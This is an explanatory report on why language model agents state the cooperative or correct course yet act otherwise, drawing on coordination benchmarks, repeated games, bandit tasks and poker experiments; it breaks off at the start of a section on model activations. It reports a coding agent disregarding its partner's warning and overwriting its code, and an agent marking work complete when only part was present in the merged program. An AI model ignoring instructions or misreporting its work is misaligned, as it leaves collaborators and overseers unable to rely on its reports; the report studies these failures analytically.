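# Why language model agents describe cooperation correctly yet fail to carry it out

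## What it means to describe cooperation and to carry it out

A language model agent is a language model that runs in a loop, in which it observes, writes text and takes actions, such as making a move in a game, messaging a partner or editing a file. Developers can set several agents to work on one job, and researchers have been testing how well they cooperate. They have repeatedly found that an agent describes cooperation correctly and then fails to carry it out. For example, it names the best joint move, predicts what its partner will do or promises to do half of the work, but its next action doesn't match what it said. In this report, a "say-do gap" is any difference between what an agent says should or will happen and what the agent does.

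*AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), a news article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives an example in which two agents were adding features to the same program. Each worked on its own branch, a separate copy of the code that would later be merged with the other. Agent A was adding a type for GUIDs, a kind of long identifier. It warned agent B that if B added the same type and the header above it, "that WILL create a merge conflict". Agent B answered, "I'll add the COMPLETE section (lines 72-81) to my branch", and listed A's GUID type among the contents. In HAI's reading, B acknowledged the warning, disregarded it and overwrote A's code.

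The exchange comes from *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for pairs of coding agents, which classifies the case as "work overlap". A had told B that the text pattern for a GUID includes the curly braces around the code. B's copy of the pattern left them out, the merge kept B's copy, and the GUID tests failed.

B made the edit it announced, so "the agent said one thing and did another" is too coarse a description even of this small case. B failed to act on A's warning and on an instruction in both agents' prompts to prevent merge conflicts by dividing the file into sections that do not overlap. Its message may have been an attempt to avoid a conflict, since two branches that contain identical text merge without trouble, but the two versions were not identical.

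### How an agent produces words and actions

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model agent as a model and a harness. The harness is ordinary code around the model that builds the prompts, tracks the state of the task, processes the model's answers and calls outside tools.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model then generates either a final message to the user, which ends the cycle, or a tool call, such as a command to print a file. If it generates a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of calls.

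Many models also write a reasoning trace before the answer or action. In Codex, the trace, the tool call, the tool's result and the closing message are separate items in a list. The trace can influence the call because the model generates the call with the trace in its context. But no step in the loop checks that the call matches the trace, so if the trace recommended one command and the model emitted another, the harness would still run the second. A sensible trace is therefore weak evidence of what determined the action.

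The closing message is also a separate output from the work. In Bolin's example, the message tells the user that the agent has added a file, but earlier tool calls made any changes to the disk. The loop would still end normally if the message were wrong.

When two agents work together, sending a message is an action like any other. The CooperBench agents have one tool for sending messages and others for files and the terminal. Each agent works in its own isolated container, and a message from one appears in the other's prompt at the next step. B could therefore read A's warning but not open A's files.

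Every model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows past a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. An agreement made early in a long run may then remain only in condensed form.

Experimenters often separate words from actions more than the agent loop does, by asking in one prompt what the partner will do next and in another for the agent's own move. Unless the harness copies the prediction into the second prompt, the model chooses its move without the prediction in its context. A mismatch between the prediction and the move is still informative, but it is a different finding from a mismatch between a reasoning trace and the action that directly follows it.

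### Four things an agent may say

Studies of the say-do gap collect several kinds of statement, and each sets its own standard for what the agent should do next.

| Statement | Example | What counts as acting on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The right policy | "The two of us should take turns." | Making the move that the policy prescribes for this agent in this round |
| A prediction of the partner | "My partner will play rock." | Making the best reply to the predicted move |
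| A promise | "I will edit only lines 40 to 60." | Doing so, in time for the partner to rely on it |
| A report of work | "I have added both parameters." | Having done the work before sending the report |

A statement of policy commits an agent least. An agent that answers "both players should cooperate" has answered a question about the game, but it may have no instruction to play that way. Before calling a departure from the policy a failure, the evaluator has to show that the agent had the goal the policy serves.

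An agent needs a goal as well as a prediction to choose an action. Van Duijn and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors, where a player who wants to win and knows that the opponent always plays rock will play paper. Predicting rock takes only literal theory of mind, the ability to predict another agent's behavior, while playing paper takes functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to that behavior.

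A promise is about what the agent itself will do, and a partner may rely on it when planning its own work. A broken promise therefore does more harm than a wrong prediction, because the partner's work can fail too. Timing also matters, since keeping a promise helps little once the partner has already worked around the missing piece.

A report describes work already done, so the evaluator checks it against the state of the files. Khatua and colleagues describe an agent that announced it would add two parameters to a function and later marked the item complete, but the merged program contained only one of them. The report may have been false, or the merge may have dropped a line. Someone would have to check the agent's own branch to find out which.

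### Cooperation, coordination and cheap talk

Cooperation means acting so that a partner or the group does better. For example, an agent cooperates when it sends its partner a figure the partner needs.

Coordination means fitting one's actions to a partner's so that the joint result works. Agents need to do this even when their interests do not conflict. For example, two oncoming drivers pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, but collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right.

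Good intentions and individual skill are not enough for coordination. In an experiment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on the American practice of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and another copy on a convention of pulling left, which they took from India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. Each trained model had learned a workable rule, but the two rules were incompatible. *Multi-Agent Risks* calls this miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together, and reserves "conflict" for failures between agents with different goals.

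Game theorists use the Nash equilibrium to describe stable outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines it as a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own. "Everyone keeps left" is an equilibrium because a driver who switches alone gains nothing.

An equilibrium can be a poor outcome. Suppose two players each earn 10 if both choose the first option, 1 if both choose the second, and nothing if they differ. Both choosing the second option is also an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone earns nothing instead of 1.

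In a social dilemma, each agent gains by not cooperating, but all do worse if none cooperates. In a fishing village, for example, each fisher earns more by taking extra fish, but if they all do, the stock collapses.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners each choose whether to confess and implicate the other. A lone confessor goes free while the partner serves ten years. If both confess, they serve five years each, and if both refuse, they serve two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy scores these outcomes 4 for freedom, 3 for two years, 2 for five years and 0 for ten. If the partner confesses, a prisoner gets 2 by confessing and 0 by refusing. If the partner refuses, the prisoner gets 4 by confessing and 3 by refusing. Confessing scores higher either way, so both confess and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had refused. Mutual confession is the only Nash equilibrium.

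Language models face dilemmas of this sort. *Multi-Agent Risks* describes GovSim, a benchmark in which 15 models managed shared resources such as a lake or a pasture. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

Cheap talk consists of messages that bind nobody and don't themselves lower the sender's payoff. Examples are one driver telling another "I'll keep left" and one prisoner assuring the other that neither will confess.

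The driver's message is credible because a driver who expects the other to believe "I'll keep left" has every reason to keep left, whereas the prisoner's assurance is not credible because a prisoner does better by confessing whatever the partner believes. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, therefore reject both the view that communication generally leads to efficient outcomes and the view that talk is never credible. Games in which the players want to match but prefer different options fall between these two cases. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, showed that talk brings about some coordination in such games but cannot make it complete if there is even a small conflict of interest.

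The two coding agents were close to the drivers' end of this range. The benchmark merges their work and runs the tests for both features, and both agents fail if the system cannot resolve a merge conflict. Because their interests were so nearly aligned, in theory each agent had little reason to lie about its plans or ignore its partner's, and a message should have been enough for them to coordinate.

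### Four candidate explanations

There are at least four plausible reasons why agents describe the cooperative course but don't follow it, and more than one may apply to the same agent.

The model's description of the game may not determine its move. It may answer correctly when a prompt asks about the game, but generate its move by a different process when a prompt asks for one. A correct answer followed by a wrong move in a one-step task, with the rules in view and nothing to remember, would support this explanation, while a move that changed whenever the description did would be evidence against it. Some evidence against it comes from a game recounted by van Duijn and colleagues, in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, could predict that its partner would alternate between two options, yet kept choosing its own preferred option. Coordination improved when the experimenters had the model predict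 the partner's move before each choice. In that game, at least, a description could influence the move when it was already in the context.

Another possibility is that the agent forgets the plan while carrying it out. CooperBench allows each agent up to 100 actions, which is enough for it to drift. If an agent followed the plan at first and departed from it later, that would support this explanation, especially if a reminder put the agent back on course. A departure at the first step, immediately after the plan, would count against it. Forgetting does not explain agent B's behavior well, because B's reply mentioned "your guid type", which shows that A's claim to that piece of work was still in B's context.

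The agent may instead pursue another objective, such as its own score or the completion of its own part. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models cooperated less than traditional language models in public goods games, where players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. If a small reward for helping restores cooperation and nothing else has changed, that is a sign of a competing objective. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports this pattern for some models, in a setting where helping had no downside for the agent even without the reward. Failures to cooperate that hurt the agent by its own measure of success would be evidence against a competing objective. Agent B's conduct is hard to classify because CooperBench assigns each agent one feature, and an agent intent on finishing its feature might well have taken over the whole section.

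Finally, the agent may be unable to see what its partner has done. Khatua and colleagues consider this common to the failures they examined, with each agent acting without knowing for certain what the other has edited. One test is to give the agent access to its partner's files and change nothing else. A drop in failures would support the explanation, though it would be weaker if agents made the same mistakes in games where the prompt lists every earlier move of both players. A had described the pattern to B, including the braces, but B could not inspect A's branch to check that description. It is unclear whether seeing the file would have changed B's edit.

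## Experiments that ask for a prediction and then watch the play

One way to look for a say-do gap is to have a model play a repeated game, ask it what its partner will do next, and compare the prediction with the model's own move. If the model predicts its partner's move correctly but still plays badly, misunderstanding the partner can't explain the bad play.

### GPT-4 and a partner who takes turns

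Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, used this method on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, three OpenAI models that are now several generations old. The models played 1,224 ten-round matches across 144 different games, each with two players and two options per player. In every round, the model received the rules and a record of earlier rounds, then chose an option. The researchers labeled the options F and J so that the models could not rely on familiar words such as "cooperate". The models did well in games that reward self-interest, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and related games, and worse in games that require coordination.

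GPT-4 was uncooperative in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it showed no say-do gap. After its partner defected (chose not to cooperate) once, GPT-4 never cooperated again. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round. In their version of the game, a player whose partner cooperates earns 10 points by defecting and 8 by cooperating, so GPT-4 used what it knew to earn the most points.

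The Battle of the Sexes, the alternation game mentioned earlier, gave a different result. In this game, a couple wants to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. The table shows the payoffs in points, GPT-4's first and its partner's second.

| | Partner chooses football | Partner chooses ballet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 chooses football | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| GPT-4 chooses ballet | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

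People who play this game repeatedly often settle into taking turns. The researchers therefore paired GPT-4 with a simple program that alternated between the two options, starting with GPT-4's preferred option. GPT-4 chose that option every time, so it matched its partner in five of the ten rounds and earned 50 points. Following the partner's pattern would have earned it 85.

GPT-4 did the same when the researchers reordered or relabeled the options, or replaced points with dollars or coins. When they gradually changed the payoffs to favor ballet, GPT-4 switched to ballet and then chose it every time.

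The researchers next asked GPT-4 to predict the partner's move. It predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 onward as a player, and from round 3 when shown the same match as an outside observer. If it had acted on its predictions from round 5, it would have chosen ballet in rounds 6, 8 and 10 and earned 21 more points.

Finally, they had GPT-4 predict its partner's move before choosing its own, and it began to alternate in round 6. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) report in the journal version of the study, which added Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B, that the alternation began in round 5. They call the technique "social chain-of-thought" prompting.

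The journal version also tested the technique with human partners. Each of 195 people played ten rounds of each game against GPT-4, which either chose directly or predicted first. In the Battle of the Sexes, predicting first led to more matching choices and higher scores for the participants. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it slightly raised mutual cooperation but did not detectably change participants' scores.

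The design made it hard for GPT-4 to use a prediction unless the prompt asked for one first. The researchers limited the model's answer to one token, a short piece of text, so GPT-4 had to detect the pattern, project it forward and find the best reply without writing anything down. When the prompt asked for a prediction first, GPT-4 could do this in separate steps.

It is less clear why the extra step helped. The prediction may have supplied information that the model had lacked when choosing, or the question may have drawn its attention to the partner. Giving GPT-4 false predictions would help separate these explanations, because if its moves changed to fit them, the content of the prediction must matter. GPT-4 may also have held out for its favorite option as a strategy to make the partner give in. That would be reasonable against some partners, but it couldn't work against a program with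 a fixed pattern.

Round numbers such as "from round 5" are also based on little data, probably a single sequence of moves. The researchers set the models to give their most probable answer each time, so repeating a match would mostly reproduce it.

### Putting a number on the gap

In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) measured how language models' predictions compare with their play. They argue that most tests of theory of mind in these models cover only the literal kind, predicting what others will do, and miss the functional kind, adapting to it. People who can predict an opponent usually use the prediction when they move, so an examiner can learn a good deal about a person from a test of prediction. Riemer and colleagues argue that examiners can't assume the same of a language model.

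The literal theory of mind loss is the distance between the moves a partner makes over a series of rounds and the moves the model predicted. The general definition allows any measure of distance and also covers predictions about intentions or beliefs. In the experiments, the loss is the percentage of moves the model predicted wrongly.

For functional theory of mind they use regret, the reward that the best policy would have earned against the same partner minus the reward that the agent earned. Over T rounds it is the sum

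(r\*₁ − r₁) + (r\*₂ − r₂) + … + (r\*_T − r_T),

where r₁ is the agent's reward in round 1 and r\*₁ is the best policy's reward in that round. Dividing by T gives the regret per round. A perfect player has a regret of zero, but even a good learner has some, because it needs a few rounds to find out what the partner does.

Neither number shows by itself whether an agent used its predictions, since an agent with high regret may have predicted badly. Riemer and colleagues therefore calculate a third quantity, the regret the agent would have had if it had made the best reply to its own prediction in each round. If its actual regret is much higher, bad predictions can't account for the difference.

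### A hundred rounds of Rock

The clearest results come from Rock, Paper, Scissors, in which a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The partner picked one move at random at the start and played it in all 100 rounds. If that move is Rock, always playing Paper earns 1 point a round. A player who chooses at random wins, ties and loses equally often, so it averages zero and has a regret of 1.0 a round.

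The base version of Llama-2 70B, a 2023 Meta model without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, correctly predicted 96.8% of its partner's moves. If it had always played the move that beats the one it predicted, it would have scored about 0.048 points a round less than perfect play. Its actual shortfall, called regret, was 0.971 points a round, hardly better than random play. The 0.048 figure assumes that the two possible errors are equally common. When the partner plays Rock, a player who expects Scissors plays Rock and ties, which is 1 point worse than winning, and a player who expects Paper plays Scissors and loses, which is 2 points worse. A wrong prediction therefore loses 1.5 points on average, and 3.2% of 1.5 is 0.048.

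| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 70B, base version | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Llama-2 70B, chat version | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| Simple tabular learner | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |

The tabular learner in the last row is a short program with no language model. It records the payoffs from each move in a table and treats untried moves as promising. It was not given the payoffs in advance. Over 100 rounds, it scored about 8 points less than the best policy, while the base version of Llama-2 scored about 97 points less.

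Riemer and colleagues saw these models mix Rock, Paper and Scissors evenly against an opponent that played the same move a hundred times. A game theorist might defend the even mix because it is the game's Nash equilibrium and no opponent can exploit it. Riemer and colleagues reply that this policy protects against the worst possible opponent, which the models were not facing. Their reply seems right for this experiment, since even a cautious player could have tried Paper for a few rounds at little risk and kept playing it for as long as it won.

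### What counted as a prediction

The 96.8% is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers gave the model the rules and a list of past rounds, each in the form "you chose this and the other player chose that". The last line broke off just before the other player's move, and the researchers took the option the model rated most probable as its prediction. After dozens of lines that all end with Rock, a model trained to continue text will continue with Rock, even if it has no concept of another player.

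When the researchers asked for the prediction as a question instead, Mixtral's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6%. When they also had it reason step by step, accuracy fell to 33.5%, about the same as guessing among three options. Mixtral's actual regret was then 0.648, lower than the 0.998 it would have had by following its predictions. So the size and even the direction of the gap between prediction and play depend on how the experimenter asks for the prediction. Riemer and colleagues think the question format hurts prediction because it is less like the plain text continuation the models were trained on.

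In the main setup, the model moved first and then gave its prediction in response to a separate prompt that included the move. The table therefore doesn't show a model ignoring a prediction that was in its context when it chose its move.

### When the model has the prediction in front of it

Riemer and colleagues then tested that case, using the technique from the GPT-4 study. They inserted Mixtral's own prediction into the prompt and asked which option was best. Mixtral's regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors fell from 0.881 with an ordinary question to 0.643. But the inserted predictions were 92% correct, and acting on them would have reduced regret to 0.119.

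They then removed the need to predict by telling Llama-3 70B Instruct, a 2024 model, exactly what the partner would play in the coming round. A player who knows the partner's move and can read the payoffs should have no regret, yet the model had a regret of 0.238 in Rock, Paper, Scissors and 1.343 in the Battle of the Sexes. Choosing a reply to a known move is in effect a single-agent task, and models also fail to act on sound reasoning in tests where they work alone.

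The prompt listed the points for each outcome and asked for a choice, but it didn't tell the model to score as highly as possible. When the researchers added that instruction, regret fell to 0.153 and 0.785. Some of the model's apparent failure to use its knowledge may therefore have been due to an unclear prompt.

Another variation suggests that the model could not work out the best reply from the rules. The moves were named with neutral letters, so the model could not use the familiar rule that paper beats rock. When the researchers left the partner's next move in the prompt but removed the record of earlier rounds, regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors rose to 1.275, worse than random play. When they instead kept the record and removed the payoffs, while still instructing the model to maximize points, regret was only 0.103. Llama-3 seems to have used the record to identify which move had been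 winning, rather than deriving the winning move from the payoffs.

Step-by-step reasoning helped in some games and hurt in others. It cut Llama-3's regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors from 0.444 to 0.213, and adding three worked examples cut it further to 0.121. In the Battle of the Sexes, reasoning alone raised regret from 1.391 to 2.475, but adding the worked examples brought it down to 0.526. Riemer and colleagues did not report results for a model that had both the partner's next move and room to reason, which would have been the most direct test of whether it can find the best reply.

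A stronger model, Mistral Large 2, showed a smaller gap in Rock, Paper, Scissors. With ordinary questions, its regret was 0.181, and it would have been 0.133 if the model had followed its predictions. But in the Battle of the Sexes, its regret was 1.955 even though its partner chose the same option every time, and following its predictions would have reduced that to 0.575. A mismatch loses the model 7 or 10 points, so it failed to match its partner in roughly a quarter of the rounds. Putting the prediction in the prompt lowered regret only to 1.724. Having the model summarize the game and then reason about it lowered regret to 0.498, so here it apparently needed room to reason more than it needed the prediction.

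Van Duijn and colleagues list three explanations for the gap between literal and functional theory of mind. The model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but not use it unprompted, or it may represent the partner's beliefs internally in a way that does not affect its choice of action. GPT-4 improved after predicting first, which fits the second explanation. Llama-3 failed even when it was shown the partner's move, which fits the first, though the ability it lacked was finding the best reply, not predicting the partner.

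The third explanation is about what happens inside the model, so prompts alone can't settle whether it is right. In the experiment that Van Duijn and colleagues consider decisive, researchers would alter a model's internal representation of a partner's belief during a game such as Hanabi and check whether the model's moves changed. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. As far as Van Duijn and colleagues know, nobody has run this experiment.

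### Low regret is not the same as cooperation

Regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best score it could have earned for itself, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating with a partner who always cooperates counts as a failure to adapt. Riemer and colleagues used the same payoffs as the GPT-4 study, where an agent that does this earns 8 points when it could have earned 10 by defecting, which gives it a regret of 2. The problem is minor in the Battle of the Sexes, because matching the partner helps both players.

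The measure does reward cooperation when the partner retaliates. Riemer and colleagues also used a partner that plays tit for tat, copying whatever the agent did in the previous round. The best policy is then to cooperate until the final round, which earns about 8 points a round, while constant defection earns about 5. With ordinary questions, Llama-3 had a regret of 2.77, close to the 3 points a round that constant defection would lose, so it failed to cooperate even where cooperation was in its own interest. But this is weaker evidence of a gap between prediction and play, because the models' predictions were also much worse against partners that react.

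A model that gets better at lowering its regret could therefore become less cooperative. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado compared models with and without explicit reasoning in six games of cooperation and punishment. The reasoning models cooperated less, and in repeated games, groups with more reasoning models earned less in total.

### Does the gap persist in reasoning models?

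Most of the models in these experiments date from before developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Riemer and colleagues did test one such reasoning model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Against the partner that always plays the same move in Rock, Paper, Scissors, its regret was 0.074, slightly lower than the tabular learner's.

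However, the model predicted only 63.7% of the moves correctly, and following those predictions would have given a regret of 0.544. It now played better than it predicted, the reverse of the original gap. It also had lower regret than its predictions implied in the Battle of the Sexes and the Prisoner's Dilemma when the partner repeated one move. A test of predictions alone would have ranked it far below the base version of Llama-2, which lost about thirteen times as many points in play.

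The model may have repeated whatever move had just won. That policy requires no prediction and works perfectly against a partner who never changes. It would also fit the model's much worse result, a regret of 0.906, against a Rock, Paper, Scissors partner that always played the move that beat the model's previous one.

Low regret may not be enough to count as theory of mind. Riemer and colleagues accept that an agent can adapt well without any explicit model of its partner, and they define functional theory of mind by results alone. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) is stricter and requires the agent to behave as if it has a model of what others know and want, updates that model from what it observes, and uses it to decide. A game against a partner who always plays Rock can't show whether an agent meets this stricter condition, because an agent that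 tracks the partner's intentions and one that repeats its last winning move will both play Paper. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures* uses richer games, including one in which two players try to converge on the same word and one in which a player must judge how confidently a partner will understand a clue.

On a different kind of test, newer models can be much better at identifying a speaker's mental state than at choosing what follows from it. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on extracts from real conversations, such as counseling sessions and attempts at persuasion. In one task, the models read an extract and chose the best of four descriptions of a speaker's beliefs, wishes, emotions or trust. In the other, they saw only a description of the speaker's mental state and chose which of four continuations fitted it. GPT-5, a reasoning model, scored 93–95%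 on the first task and 15–17% on the second, where guessing would give 25%. Gemini 3 Pro did well on both, scoring 80–87% on the second.

Scores below chance suggest that something about the wrong options led models to choose them. Yadav and colleagues had another model write those options to closely resemble the right answer. When they substituted unrelated continuations, scores rose by 44 to 83 percentage points. The hard version was still solvable. On 20 sampled items, a professional counselor got every one right, and a second expert got 80%, the same as Gemini 3 Pro. Yadav and colleagues conclude that most models can identify mental states but can't use them.

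In DialToM, the model predicts what a person will say next, given that person's state of mind. Unlike in the game experiments, it has no partner, makes no move and earns no reward. Under Riemer and colleagues' definitions, predicting another's behavior is literal theory of mind, so DialToM's "functional" task is closer to a harder test of prediction. GPT-5's low score shows that inferring a mental state and forecasting behavior from it are separate skills, but it gives little evidence of whether GPT-5 would act on a forecast.

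Another DialToM result bears on whether models can use reasoning they don't produce themselves. A weaker Mistral model's score rose from 6% to 60% when Yadav and colleagues gave it Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, but only to 7% with GPT-5's. The researchers had masked direct references to the answer options, but the text still eliminated wrong continuations one by one, so the weaker model may have had little left to work out.

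Longer reasoning does not reliably help either. Van Duijn and colleagues describe results from Decrypto, a word-guessing game in which a model interacts with a partner over a sustained exchange. Reasoning models did worse at the game than older models without reasoning training. In other tests of theory of mind, accuracy tended to fall as the reasoning grew longer, but results improved with a method that had the model propose several hypotheses about a person's mental state and check them against the person's actions.

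The gap between good prediction and near-random play therefore varies between language models. It was large in older models that had to answer immediately, smaller in Mistral Large 2 in the simplest game, and reversed in the one reasoning model that Riemer and colleagues tested. It is less clear whether today's reasoning models still fail to use a correct prediction, because DialToM and Decrypto don't compare a model's forecast of a partner's move with its own reply. A more direct test would run the same games on current models and collect the prediction from the reasoning that leads directly to the move.

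## Tests of one agent alone: sound reasoning followed by the wrong action

An agent working alone has no partner to misread and nobody to make promises to, so if it works out the right action and then takes a different one, cooperation can't be the cause. Researchers call this failure the knowing-doing gap. It is narrower than the say-do gap because it covers only cases in which the agent had the right answer.

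An early report that models could describe what to do in a game but not do it came from BALROG, a 2024 benchmark by Paglieri and colleagues that tests language models on games. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, credit the finding to BALROG and another 2024 benchmark. They add that those games were too complex for anyone to measure the gap precisely, so they used a much simpler task.

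### A room full of buttons

The task is a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in the study of decision-making. The prompt places the model in a room with several colored buttons. Each button gives a random reward around a fixed average that the model isn't told, and the model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible. Pressing the button with the best record is a good way to earn reward now, but trying another might reveal a better one.

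The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, balances these two aims by giving each button a score:

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of presses of that button. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the player learns more about the button. The player always presses the button with the highest score. A button that the player has never pressed has n = 0 and an infinite score, so the rule tries every button once before it repeats any.

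Schmied and colleagues print a case in which the player had pressed blue four times and green seven times. The correct scores are:

| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue | 4 | 0.49 | 1.09 | 1.58 |
| Green | 7 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 1.62 |
| Any other | 0 | none yet | infinite | infinite |

The rule therefore requires pressing an untried button. Gemma 2 27B, a Google model from 2024, wrote out the formula correctly but calculated somewhat inaccurate scores of 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green. It gave the other buttons an infinite score and added, "We'll explore these later". Then it wrote, "The button with the highest UCB value is green", and pressed green.

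To measure how often this happens, the researchers had the model play 64 of these games. At every press, they told it to write down the UCB rule, calculate the scores and act on them. They counted a rationale as correct if it gave the right button the highest score, even if the numbers were slightly wrong. By that standard, 89% of the rationales were correct according to the paper's appendix, or 87% according to its main text.

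When the reasoning was correct, the model pressed the right button only about 24% of the time. About 64% of the time it pressed the "greedy" button, the highest-scoring one it had already tried. The other 12% of presses were neither.

Every greedy error in these figures is a failure to try a new button, so the figures describe a narrower failure than they seem to. Once a player has tried every button, the greedy choice is the same as the right choice and counts as right. A button that the model avoids also stays untried, so the same reluctance can count as an error again at each later press. "Knowing" is not very demanding here either, since the model only has to write "infinite" beside a button it has never pressed.

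Other results also suggest that the model has trouble trying new options. Its play improved a great deal when the harness made it press every button once at the start. In the 2025 version of the paper, Schmied and colleagues report that Gemma 2 27B then came close to matching UCB. Misunderstanding the instructions is a less likely cause, because strongly worded prompts, including hints that an infinite score always wins, produced similar results.

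Greedy play doesn't always reduce reward. With 20 buttons and only 50 presses, UCB uses 40% of its presses to try each button once, and the two larger Gemma models finished with less regret than UCB did. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short game. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen et al., 2026) reports that agents trained to imitate UCB outperformed it by favoring options that had already given high rewards. The Gemma result still shows a gap between reasoning and action, because the model was told to follow UCB and had worked out what UCB required, but it is weaker evidence that the model was bad at earning reward.

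### What training changed

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 with reinforcement learning. The model wrote its reasoning and chose a button, and training reinforced the reasoning and choices that earned more reward. Regret generally fell. In games with ten buttons, the 2B model tried about 40% of them before training, and training raised this by about 12 percentage points. Adding a one-point bonus for each new button during training raised the share to 70%.

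Without written reasoning, the trained 2B model did barely as well as the untrained model did with it. When the researchers raised the reasoning limit from 256 tokens to 512, the trained 2B model caught up with the trained 9B model.

Schmied and colleagues conclude that the training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but their evidence is indirect. They trained the smaller models but measured the gap in the 27B model, because the smaller ones had trouble calculating the scores. A model that tries more buttons after training may have become better at acting on its reasoning, or it may just have learned to press new buttons.

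In another experiment, they trained models to copy UCB's choices, either with the calculations written out or with only the choices. Both versions played about as well as UCB. A model can therefore learn to make good choices without stating why, so better play after training doesn't prove that its words and actions have become more closely connected.

### Which step fails in poker

In the button example, Gemma wrote that green had the highest score and then pressed green, so its action matched its stated conclusion. Its mistake was drawing that conclusion from a list in which other buttons had infinite scores. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, separately measured the step from reasoning to conclusion and the step from conclusion to action in Texas Hold'em poker. Poker has opponents, but Wang compared each decision with a fixed rule that any player could apply alone.

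Wang's rule compares equity with pot odds. Equity is roughly the player's chance of winning the hand. Pot odds are the cost of staying in, divided by the size of the pot after the player has paid. If the pot holds 15 chips and staying in costs 10, the pot odds are 10/25, or 0.4, so a player needs a better than 40% chance of winning to profit by calling. The rule is to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call.

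The step from conclusion to action was reliable. When the prompt asked for the decision on a line of its own, the action differed from that line in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. (Only 62% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's responses included the line.)

Wang also tried a cruder method, a program that searched the model's free text for phrases such as "should raise", and found a mismatch of 26% for Haiku and 22% for Flash-Lite. The program took the last such phrase it found, which was often an option the model had mentioned only in passing, so most of this apparent say-do gap came from misreading the text.

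The step from reasoning to conclusion was less reliable. Wang had Haiku write its estimate of equity, its estimate of the pot odds, the rule and its decision on four labeled lines. Its decisions matched the reference action in 62% of 1,928 cases. Of the 653 errors that Wang could analyze, 38% came with an estimate of equity that was off by more than 0.15, and another 29% were close calls. In the remaining 33%, or 218 decisions, the estimates were plausible and the rule was correct, but the decision didn't follow from them. (Wang's closing section puts this share at 65%, which conflicts with the paper's own results and is probably left over from an earlier draft.)

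In one of these cases, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The rule was to raise if equity was above 0.217, but Haiku called, explaining that raising was "not justified given the hand's marginal strength".

All but one of the 218 errors were too cautious in this way. A model that couldn't compare two numbers would make mistakes in both directions, so a general impression that the hand was weak seems to have overridden Haiku's calculation. But for DeepSeek-Reasoner, which was trained in reasoning, misapplying the rule accounted for only 8% of the errors Wang could analyze.

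It is debatable whether Haiku was failing to follow its own rule, because it copied the line containing the rule word for word from the prompt, as instructed. Someone who thought the rule was bad poker could also copy it and then use their own judgment. It isn't obvious that a player with a 42% chance of winning should raise against several opponents.

Wang's next experiment partly supports this reading. When the prompt made clear that the rule was binding, by telling Haiku to apply it mechanically and add no caveats, misapplications fell by about half, from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. The remaining errors are better evidence of a knowing-doing gap, because Haiku made them despite an explicit instruction to follow the rule.

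An earlier study, *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026), also found a knowing-doing gap in poker. It used another model, GPT-4.1-mini, to score how consistent each reasoning trace was with the action, from 0 to 2. A single score like this can't show whether the playing model drew the wrong conclusion or failed to carry out the right one.

### Evidence from inside a model

All of these results depend on what a model writes. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also examines a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The researchers used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as an agent that had to collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal in a small maze drawn in text. The prompt showed the whole maze at every step, so the agent had nothing to remember. They recorded 200 runs with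 3,194 decisions.

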